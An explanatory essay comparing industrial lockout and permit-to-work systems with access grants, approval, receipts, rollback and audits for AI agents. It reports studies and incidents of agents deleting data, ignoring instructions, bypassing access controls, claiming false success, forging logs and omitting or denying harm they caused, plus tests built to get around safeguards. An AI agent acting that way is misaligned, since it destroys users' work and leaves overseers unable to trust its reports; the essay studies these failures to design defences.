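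The fitters have to run the pump to find out whether its new seal leaks. OSHA requires them to clear away tools and people, remove the locks and run the test, then cut the power and put the locks back on before they do any more work.

### When the owner of a lock has gone home

If a worker has gone home with the key, OSHA lets the employer remove the lock, but only under a written procedure that is as safe as having the worker remove it. The employer must verify that the worker isn't on site, make all reasonable efforts to reach them, and make sure they know the lock is gone before they resume work there.

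The first step makes sure the worker isn't inside the machine. The last step is easier to overlook, but it protects a fitter who comes back on Monday believing his lock is still on the switch and could otherwise put his hands into the pump.

Agents leave things behind as well. A run that crashes may leave an exclusive lock on the orders table. A run that finishes may leave a grant that nobody has revoked, so the table stays open to an agent with no current task. OSHA's steps work for both, with some changes:

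| OSHA's step | Lock left by a crashed run | Grant that nobody revoked |
|---|---|---|
| Verify that the worker isn't on site | Check that the run has ended and that none of its commands are still running | Suspend the access first, then check whether anything still uses it |
| Try to reach the worker | Ask the engineer who started the run | Ask the engineer named in the register |
| Tell the worker before work resumes | Have the database refuse writes that carry the old lock's number | Refuse the old credential and return the reason |

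An employer can take time to find the owner of a forgotten padlock, because the machine stays off in the meantime. A forgotten grant leaves the system exposed, so its issuer should suspend it before investigating. Suspending the grant is safer than deleting it, because an important process, such as the nightly import, may turn out to depend on it, and someone may need to restore access quickly.

Some credentials, such as macaroons, are hard to revoke because a service can check them without contacting a central server, so it may not detect that somebody has withdrawn them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents usually work more slowly than ordinary programs calling each other, which leaves time to check for revocation. It also recommends giving each agent a short-lived identity with permissions for one task, instead of all its user's privileges.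 Since the PocketOS deletion, Railway has added a connection for agents that uses short-lived tokens instead of ones stored on disk, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database*, daily.dev's summary of Railway's post. Expiry limits the damage when people forget to revoke a grant, but an agent that finishes in ten minutes with a one-hour token still has 50 minutes of access it doesn't need.

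### Emergency access

Suppose the nightly import starts replacing postcodes with blanks at 3 a.m., while Okafor and Sato are asleep. Companies prepare for such cases with break-glass access, a credential that bypasses the normal grant in an emergency. UT Austin's computer science lecture *Authorization you build* recommends stronger identity checks and logging when this credential is used, and a review afterward. For destructive actions, such as deleting data, it calls for either two people or break-glass access.

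The lecture also warns programmers never to treat an absent operator as having given permission. An agent that can't get an approval should stop and return the reason, the state it observed and a proposed next step. So an agent might notice the blank postcodes and prepare a repair, but the engineer on call should be the one to use the emergency credential. The company could reasonably let more people, or even an agent, pause the import, because that is much less dangerous than rewriting orders.

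The morning after emergency access is used, someone should also replace the credential and enter the engineer's changes in the register, because other agents may have plans based on the old data. Reviewers should check whether there was really an emergency. If nobody checks, people will learn that using emergency access is quicker than requesting a grant.

### Why the agent's own report can't close the job

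An agent's report that it has finished is at best the first of the three confirmations. Agents sometimes report success when they have failed, and the Replit agent wrongly told Lemkin that nobody could restore his data.

A record made by the software around the agent is better evidence than the agent's own account. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a signed receipt for each tool call that covers its inputs, outputs and number of results. If the agent claims five results and the receipt records three, the software detects the mismatch. It can also detect calls that the agent made up or left out.

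But such a receipt shows only what the tool returned, which may not match the state of the system. In a Railway support thread, *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), a customer complained that every way of deleting a volume reported success while the volume remained. Railway's automated reply explained that one attempt had worked and that the volume was in its 48-hour waiting period. An agent relying on the success message would have reported the data gone too early. An agent relying on the list of volumes might have kept trying to delete the volume, perhaps with a more drastic command.

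*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes a read-only check for each type of action that returns true, false or unknown. "Unknown" would suit Railway's waiting period. In *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), similar checks reduced incorrect final claims by about 28 percentage points across 144 matched pairs of runs, but made no difference with a GPT model that was already cautious about claiming success.

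An accurate check can still test for the wrong thing. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of an agent asked to mark invoice 4711 as paid. The agent can send a well-formed request, the database can return success, and the next job can start without anyone comparing the lasting change with what the invoice's owner approved. That comparison should happen before any later work relies on the change.

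UT Austin's lecture puts these pieces in order. In its example, an agent is going to publish a makeup quiz for one student:

1. Intent. The agent prepares a file with the exact quiz, student and opening times, a fingerprint of the questions, and the conditions that must hold, such as that nobody has attempted the quiz.
2. Approval. A person approves that file. The approval expires after 15 minutes and works only once.
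3. Recheck. Just before publishing, software confirms that the file and the conditions haven't changed. If they have, it stops and prepares a new intent.
4. Receipt. The software records who approved what, the results of the recheck and the effects it then observes in the course system.

The last step matters most for hand-back, because somebody can check the receipt against the course system without relying on what the agent reports. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification, would also require signed receipts for calls that the software refuses or postpones, so an investigator could see what the agent had tried to do.

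### Closing the orders job

On the morning of December 9, Sato's main grant covers the 90,350 orders that still have no region:

| Step | Record |
|---|---|
| Intent | One line for each order, with its version and proposed region; the file's fingerprint |
| Approval | M. Sato at 09:20, for this file only, until 12:00 |
| Recheck | Each order's version and the region list's version, before every batch |
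| Receipt | 904 batches sent; the database shows 89,930 orders filled and 420 refused because they had changed |

Sato approves a new plan for the 420 refused orders, and the agent corrects the older regions under the separate grant. At 11:40 the agent reports that all the work is done, and Brandt, who accepted the permits on its behalf, signs to confirm this.

Sato then checks the table without using the agent. A query finds no empty regions among the 180,000 orders. Ordinary code looks up every postcode again and finds 12 orders with the wrong region, because customers corrected their addresses after the agent had filled in the regions. Sato also checks the database's log for changes to other columns, much as a mechanic would check for a wrench left in the pump, and finds that the agent made none.

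Before accepting the column, the warehouse manager asks for a test with 200 parcels, and Sato lets the sorting program read the column for the test only. Some of the parcels have no region. The job covered orders that existed at 14:00 the day before, and at one order a minute about 1,300 more have arrived since. The agent did what the permits described and Sato checked it properly, but nobody found the gap until the manager, who has to sort the parcels, tested the column. Brandt changes the shop's software to set the region whenever someone places an order or corrects a postcode, then has it fill in the new orders and fix the 12 wrong ones. The second test works, and the manager accepts the column.

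The agent had no more work to do, so Sato revoked its grants without waiting for the warehouse. Sato first checked that no commands were still running, then revoked the credential and tried to use it to change a dummy order, as a fitter presses the start button of a locked pump. The database rejected the change. Sato also deleted the allow rules that Brandt had saved during the job and closed the entries in the register.

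### What software can undo

If the regions had been wrong, Sato could have removed them. Plants can prevent and repair damage, but software can sometimes reverse it completely. Engineers can also try a command in a dry run, which is supposed to list its effects without causing them. They can take a snapshot (a copy of the data at one moment) or delay a deletion so people have time to cancel it. Snowflake's *Snowpark Container Services job service* describes a change that combines a snapshot with a delayed deletion. The company's software takes a snapshot before deleting a block of storage and deletes the snapshot later.

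Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each:

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Act |
| Restorable | Writing back the saved state | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an agreed budget |
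| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Nothing works | Never act alone |

An action is restorable only if someone saved the earlier state in full, the agent or user can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. In a draft register of 536 tools, Waghmare and Sufi label 203 as having some effect, and 115 of those as irreversible. These labels are uncertain. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, only 75 ratings matched, and most of the others moved to a class that is harder to undo.

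Restoring a snapshot can itself do damage by erasing later work. Waghmare and Sufi tried to undo an agent's edit to a file after someone else had edited the same file. Restoring the whole file erased the later edit in all eight tests. A method that merged the two versions kept the later edit when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and stopped for human input when they were on the same line.

The orders table has the same problem on a larger scale. Restoring the snapshot from before the job would remove the bad regions, along with 1,300 new orders and thousands of corrected postcodes. A narrower undo is possible because the main permits allowed writes only where the region was empty, so Sato knows what the old value was. If the agent's write left order 48213 at version 8, the reversal would be:

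`UPDATE orders SET delivery_region = NULL WHERE order_id = 48213 AND version = 8`

The version check skips any order that has since changed, and Sato looks at those separately. The software would have to save each old region value before the agent replaced it under the separate grant.

Agents seldom have this kind of undo. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds that rollback is the rarest capability among the systems it covers, and rarer still for outside effects such as payments. *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats rewinding the agent and undoing its effects on the world as separate operations, though they are easy to confuse. If Brandt rewinds a conversation to before a deletion, the agent loses its record of the deletion, but the rows are still gone.

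### Acting before the answer arrives

In a July 2026 agenda, Gekker and colleagues suggest using rollback to reduce the time agents spend waiting for approval. An agent would carry out sensitive actions tentatively before anyone approved them, and the system would undo any that were refused. The team presents this as a project for engineers to attempt and leaves open which actions are reversible, how to limit the overhead of rollback and how to show a chain of actions to a reviewer.

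A rough calculation shows when this would save time. Suppose approval takes w minutes, reviewers refuse a share q of requests, and each refusal costs c minutes of undoing and wasted work. Acting first saves time on average if

(1 − q)w > qc

If approval takes 15 minutes and people refuse 3% of individual Claude Code prompts, acting first saves time unless each refusal wastes more than about eight hours. For whole plans, which people refuse 39% of the time, the limit is about 23 minutes. Acting first therefore looks much better for small steps than for plans, although the 3% may be low only because people approve by reflex. Reviewers may also find it harder to refuse work that is already finished.

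For the orders job, tentative work would be fairly safe if the agent wrote the regions to a separate table that no other program could read, which Okafor could then approve or delete. If the warehouse could read the table, parcels might leave for the wrong depot before Okafor answered, and a rollback wouldn't return them.

That rules out tentative payments, messages and disclosures. A refund returns the money but may leave a fee, and the recipient may already have acted on the payment. Someone who has read an email still knows what it said after the sender deletes their copy. The system can instead prepare the payment or message and hold it until somebody approves it, which saves the agent some work without sending anything.

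Reading can disclose information too. An agent that has read a customer's address can leak it by visiting a URL that contains it. Waghmare and Sufi used recorded runs to test a rule that requires approval for such visits after an agent has read data. The rule would have required approval at the harmful action in all 29 attacks where they could identify that action, compared with 18 for a rule that covered only writes. It would also have added nine prompts across 1,209 harmless runs. All 11 additional catches depended on treating a web visit as a possible leak, so a system for tentative actions can't assume that everything labeled "read" is safe to do first.

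### When the backup fails

In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 lost the finished edit of the second series of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show due to start the next month. The newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the production company had given an AI agent access to the server and that the agent had deleted the edit. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* and Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) also covered the story, and the Euronews article cited Aftonbladet's figure of hundreds of days of lost work.

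TV4 denies that an agent was involved. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4's investigation found human error. Aftonbladet's sources were anonymous in the coverage abroad, and TV4 has a reputation to protect. But TV4's account is the only one based on a published finding, so the case shouldn't count as an accident caused by an agent.

The incident is still a good example of a failed backup, regardless of who deleted the files. Editors had to recut the series from the surviving raw footage, and TV4 moved the premiere to 2027. An approval system that classed the deletion as restorable because a backup existed would have allowed it.

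A backup, like an isolation, should be tested before a job relies on it. Somebody should restore it to a separate place and compare it with the original. The agent's credential must not give access to the backup, since PocketOS lost its backups along with the volume that held them.

Someone must also decide who carries out the recovery. *POLAR* (2026) describes two research systems that automate it: SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step and runs these actions in reverse order after a failure, and STRATUS has an undo agent that keeps a list of other agents' actions. Such systems are useful when the reversal is known in advance. When it isn't, an agent may make things worse by acting on its first mistake, as the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). The agent that caused the damage should lose its access while a person finds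 out what happened. The repair is then a new job, with its own permit and hand-back.

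## How well these systems work and how they decay

Permits, locks and checks take time, and it is hard to find out how many accidents they prevent. Most of the evidence concerns the American lockout rule.

### Did the lockout rule save lives?

When OSHA issued its lockout rule in 1989, it forecast that the rule would prevent about 122 deaths, 28,400 injuries causing lost workdays, and 31,900 lesser injuries a year. These forecasts can't show whether the rule worked.

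In 2000, OSHA reviewed the lockout rule and concluded that it had reduced deaths from machines starting unexpectedly by 20% to 55% in the car and steel industries. That range combines an annual rate with a total. The 20% is the car workers' union's figure for the yearly decline between 1989 and 1997, which would compound to a fall of about 83% over eight years. The 55% is the steelworkers' union's figure for the total fall over seven years at ten steel companies.

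OSHA also cited a study of Maine's wood industry that compared 157 injured workers with 251 uninjured ones. The injured workers were about a third as likely to work somewhere with a lockout program. OSHA conceded that this didn't establish a direct link between lockout programs and fewer injuries. Sawmills with lockout programs probably also train their staff better and put guards on their saws, which might explain some of the difference.

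Bulzacchelli, Vernick and colleagues (2007) point out in *Effects of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's control of hazardous energy* that the car figures covered only the years after the rule. The steel figures gave lockout deaths only as a share of all deaths, and that share can fall because other deaths rise.

Their own study is a better test because it has a comparison group. They counted deaths involving machinery in American manufacturing from 1980 to 2001. The death rate hardly changed in the ten years before the rule took effect, then fell by an average of 4.59% a year. But in construction, which the rule doesn't cover, the yearly decline also sped up, from 1.08% to 4.53%.

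After adjustment for changes in the economy and the workforce, manufacturing had an estimated seven more deaths a year under the rule, but chance could easily explain the difference. The margin of error runs from roughly 20 fewer deaths to 35 more. OSHA had assumed that the rule would prevent 85% of deaths from hazardous energy, or 64 to 113 deaths a year in this group, but the rule almost certainly fell short of that.

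This doesn't mean that padlocks don't work. Bulzacchelli and colleagues suggest that some employers were already using lockout before 1990 and that many others ignored the rule afterward. A second study fits that explanation. For *Circumstances of Fatal Lockout/Tagout-Related Injuries in Manufacturing* (2008), Bulzacchelli, Vernick and colleagues read OSHA's summaries of 592 fatal incidents from 1984 to 1997:

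| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nobody attempted lockout | 348 |
| Probably nobody attempted lockout | 55 |
| Somebody attempted lockout but made a mistake | 31 |
| Workers controlled the energy but equipment failed | 7 |
| The summary doesn't make it clear | 151 |

Nobody had tried to lock out the machine in about nine in ten of the deaths whose summaries were clear enough to tell. Among all cases, workers definitely hadn't tried in 59.6% before the rule and 57.2% after it. These figures don't measure compliance, because workers who lock out properly seldom appear in records of deaths.

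Comparable figures for permits are harder to find, partly because what counts as a permit failure is less obvious. At Castleford, the three permits covered ordinary jobs, and the raking had no permit. Reviewers might disagree about whether that was a permit failure or a failure to recognize the hazard.

### What inspectors find

OSHA cited employers for 1,863 lockout violations in fiscal year 2026, making lockout the third most-cited standard, according to *OSHA Releases Top 10 Most-Cited Workplace Safety Standards* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026). The final count for fiscal year 2025 was 2,562, according to *OSHA reveals final ‘Top 10’ data for FY 2025* (Safety+Health).

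The 27% drop is weak evidence that workplaces became safer. The 2026 count is preliminary, and OSHA announced it two weeks before the fiscal year ended. Citations also fell for all ten of the most-cited standards, so OSHA may have carried out fewer inspections.

*Lockout/Tagout's Evidence Gap* (2026), in Occupational Health & Safety, counts 4,771 violations for 2025, a larger total because it includes states that run their own safety programs. Of these, 1,491 were about written procedures, 1,000 about training and 920 about periodic inspections, while almost none were about a missing lock.

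That seems to contradict the study of deaths, in which most workers hadn't used a lock. The likely reason is that an inspector can find a missing document on any day, but can catch a missing padlock only while somebody is working on the machine.

### How a permit falls out of use

One HSG250 case study concerns a permit for entering an autoclave, a pressure vessel in which a factory made PVC. People stopped using the permit because entering the vessel had become routine.

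If skipping a check leads to an accident once in every 1,000 times, a fitter who skips it 50 times a year has a 95% chance of getting through the year without an accident, and will probably conclude that the check is a waste of time. But if 20 fitters on the site do the same, the chance of at least one accident that year is 63%.

HSE warns that permits lose their effect when a site requires them for everything. If changing a light bulb requires the same form as entering a tank, people get used to filling it in without thinking about the job. Adding permits after every accident may therefore weaken the permits for dangerous work.

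The written rules give no sign of this decay. At Deer Park, the CSB found sound procedures that staff didn't follow.

Permission controls for agents can decay too. People gradually let more through by approving prompts out of habit and saving rules that they never remove, even though the enforcement point applies every check equally strictly.

### Site checks, audits and yearly inspections

HSE recommends checking permits at the worksite and auditing a sample of them. At the worksite, a checker can see whether a valve is closed and ask the fitter what the permit doesn't allow. An audit of old permits covers many more jobs and can reveal patterns, such as an issuer who signed ten permits in five minutes, but it can't establish that anyone visited the worksite.

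An auditor who looks only at permits will miss any job done without one, such as the raking at Castleford. To find those jobs, the auditor has to pick work from the maintenance records, or walk up to people who are working, and then ask for the permit.

OSHA's lockout rule requires employers to inspect each lockout procedure at least once a year. The inspector must be an authorized employee who isn't using that procedure, since a fitter who has left out the same step for years may no longer notice. Where workers use locks, the inspector must also review each worker's responsibilities with them. People probably take more care while an inspector is watching, so the inspection is a better test of whether they know the procedure than of whether they normally follow it. The 920 citations for periodic inspections suggest that this safeguard decays too.

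### What goes wrong when agents work

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, May 2026) collected agents' failures from issues, the public reports that users post about software. It started with 16,586 issues for 13 coding tools and models. Three language models narrowed these down to 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 of them as safety failures.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied everyday work in 20,574 sessions that developers had made public. A model searched the sessions for each point where a developer objected to something the agent had done, and found 16,118 such episodes. Two people checked 200 of them and judged 93% to be genuine.

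The most common failure in both studies was ignoring an explicit instruction or limit, which occurred in 221 of the 547 issues (40%) and in 38% of the episodes. The next most common in the issues were destructive operations (134) and bypassing access controls (100). In the sessions, they were misreading what the developer wanted (27%) and reporting the work inaccurately (23%). One failure could fall into several categories.

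The studies differ widely on severity. Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the failures they studied, or 60%, as high or critical. In one failure, a developer asked an agent to set up cloud services for a small development dataset, then discovered six months later that it had chosen an enterprise-grade database. The bill was $2,400 for something that should have cost about $30.

In 90.5% of Tang and colleagues' episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust. Only 11 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse, or about one for every 1,900 sessions. People rarely file public reports about minor annoyances, but they complain to an agent about almost anything, so we would expect public reports to contain a larger share of serious damage.

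The low figure also depends on someone watching. Among problems with a resolution visible in the log, 91% were resolved only after the developer objected. Agents that run unattended don't have that protection. Developers objected less often per message over time, but a growing share of their objections were about ignored instructions and inaccurate reports.

However, Wang and colleagues found that 62 of the 72 incidents that did real damage involved no attacker. The most common cause was wrong targets, followed by unchecked authority, with 21 incidents. In those 21, the agent could take a serious action that would normally need a confirmation or a limit in a process run by people. A permit that names its target and has a separate issuer is meant to prevent both kinds of mistake.

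### How often agents report false success

About 3,600 of Tang and colleagues' episodes involve inaccurate reports by the agent, or roughly one for every six sessions. Typically the agent says a feature works or a test has passed, and the developer replies that this is wrong. The true number must be higher, because the study can't include false reports that nobody noticed.

Al Hasan and Biswas divide false reports into three types. They found 86 issues with an unsupported claim to have done something, 53 with forged evidence such as an invented log, and 50 in which the agent confidently presented unsafe or unverified work. Because the types can overlap, the share of issues with a false report could be from 16% to 35%. They label the first type "deception" but say the word describes the output, not the model's intent.

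Wang and colleagues' software inspected the files and databases after every run, so they could compare each agent's last message with what had happened. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful runs, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49. Many of these agents may not have detected the harm they had done. In 164 harmful runs by two of the models, the agent never mentioned the hazard before acting.

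These rates cover runs that had already gone wrong, so they don't measure how often an ordinary success message is false. But those are the runs where someone most needs an accurate report at hand-back.

### Which safeguards prevented harm in tests

Wang and colleagues replayed 96 reported incidents in 108 tests. The five models caused the harm in 18–33% of runs, compared with at most 1% of control runs. The researchers also ran about half of the tests with safeguards taken from the original reports or the vendors' fixes. For some of these, they wrote a harder version designed to get around the safeguard.

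| Safeguard | Harmful runs, lowest to highest model | Harmful runs in the harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 0–28% | 0–100%, with only three runs per model |
| Checks on tool calls, such as lists of allowed actions, limited credentials and spending caps | 2–5% | 10–43% |
| Tracking where data came from | 0% | 0–17% |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0% | Not tested |

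Confirmation's perfect result here came with a simulated user that approved only what the task had asked for and never got tired. The human testers in Anthropic's experiment, who let most of the dangerous commands through, are a better guide to how real users would behave. Confirmation also seems to have hindered useful work. GPT-5.6-luna completed 7 of 27 runs with it, compared with 94 of 234 without any safeguard.

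Checks on tool calls were weakest when they matched only the form of an action. In one test, a tool changed after the user had approved it. Harm followed in 15 of 16 runs when the approval was tied to the tool's name, but in none when it was tied to a fingerprint of the tool's description. This supports approving a plan by its fingerprint, as Okafor does.

### Incidents without totals

Plants and software companies count their accidents but usually not the jobs or tool calls that went well. Without those counts, even a large collection of accidents can't show how much a safeguard reduces the risk.

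Nobody had tried to lock out in 403 of the 441 lockout incidents with clear summaries, and somebody had in the other 38. These counts alone don't show how much riskier it is to work without attempting lockout, because nobody counted the jobs done with and without an attempt. If workers attempt lockout on half of all jobs, a job without an attempt is about 11 times as likely to kill someone. If they attempt it on only one job in ten, the risk is only about 1.2 times as high.

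The Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues' collection of 487 public records, has the same problem. Among the records in which a generative AI system acted, 54% of those with fully autonomous agents involved real harm, compared with 8% of those with agents that needed a person's approval. This difference does not by itself show that approval prevents most harm.

However, only 25 records involved approval, and 23 of those were flaws that researchers or companies had disclosed, none of which had hurt anyone. The percentages mostly reflect how each kind of case became public. When Kumar and colleagues excluded records from the ten largest publishers, the share of records involving harm rose from 24% to 40% across all types of agent. Readers also can't tell from the registry which safeguards work, because 390 of its records have no information on how any safeguard performed.

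The other agent studies have only partial totals. Tang and colleagues counted the sessions they examined, but one session may contain two tool calls and another 200. Wang and colleagues know exactly how many runs they made, but they built the tests from incidents, so their harm rate of 18–33% doesn't show the rate in ordinary work.

Software companies could count their operations more easily than plants could. If every call has to pass an enforcement point, that point can also count them. The total matters because twelve wrong writes would be alarming among 600 but much less so among 100,000.

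### What an audit of agent grants would sample

An audit of agents' work at the online shop could start from the work as well as from the paperwork, as the plant auditor does. The auditor should be someone other than Brandt, Okafor and Sato, who requested or issued the grants.

| What to sample | What to compare it with | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the database's own log | Grants in force at the time | Work that nobody authorized |
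| Closed grants | The calls each agent made | Permissions that the job didn't need |
| Approvals | How long the reviewer took and what the screen displayed | Approval by reflex |
| Refused calls | What the job needed | Limits so tight that people will ask for much wider ones |
| Agents' closing reports | The state of the live system | False success |
| Working credentials and saved rules | The register of open grants | Access left over from finished jobs |

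The first row matters most because only the first and last rows cover an agent that someone has connected with a borrowed password. The auditor can also test the reviewers by occasionally sending them a harmless imitation of a dangerous request.

If a share p of the grants has some fault, a random sample of n grants will include at least one faulty grant with probability

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of grants have faults, a random sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including a faulty one, and a sample of 59 has a 95% chance. Random samples often miss rare faults, so the auditor should check every grant that allows deletion.

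A yearly audit is probably too infrequent for agents, because a new model can behave differently under the same grant. Wang and colleagues reran 63 of their tests on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which caused harm in 12% of runs, compared with 15–35% for the five earlier models on the same tests. Rerunning the tests costs between $0.54 and $47 per model, so a company could afford to do it before every model change. The tests cover only mistakes that somebody has already reported, so the auditor would still need to sample the company's own jobs.
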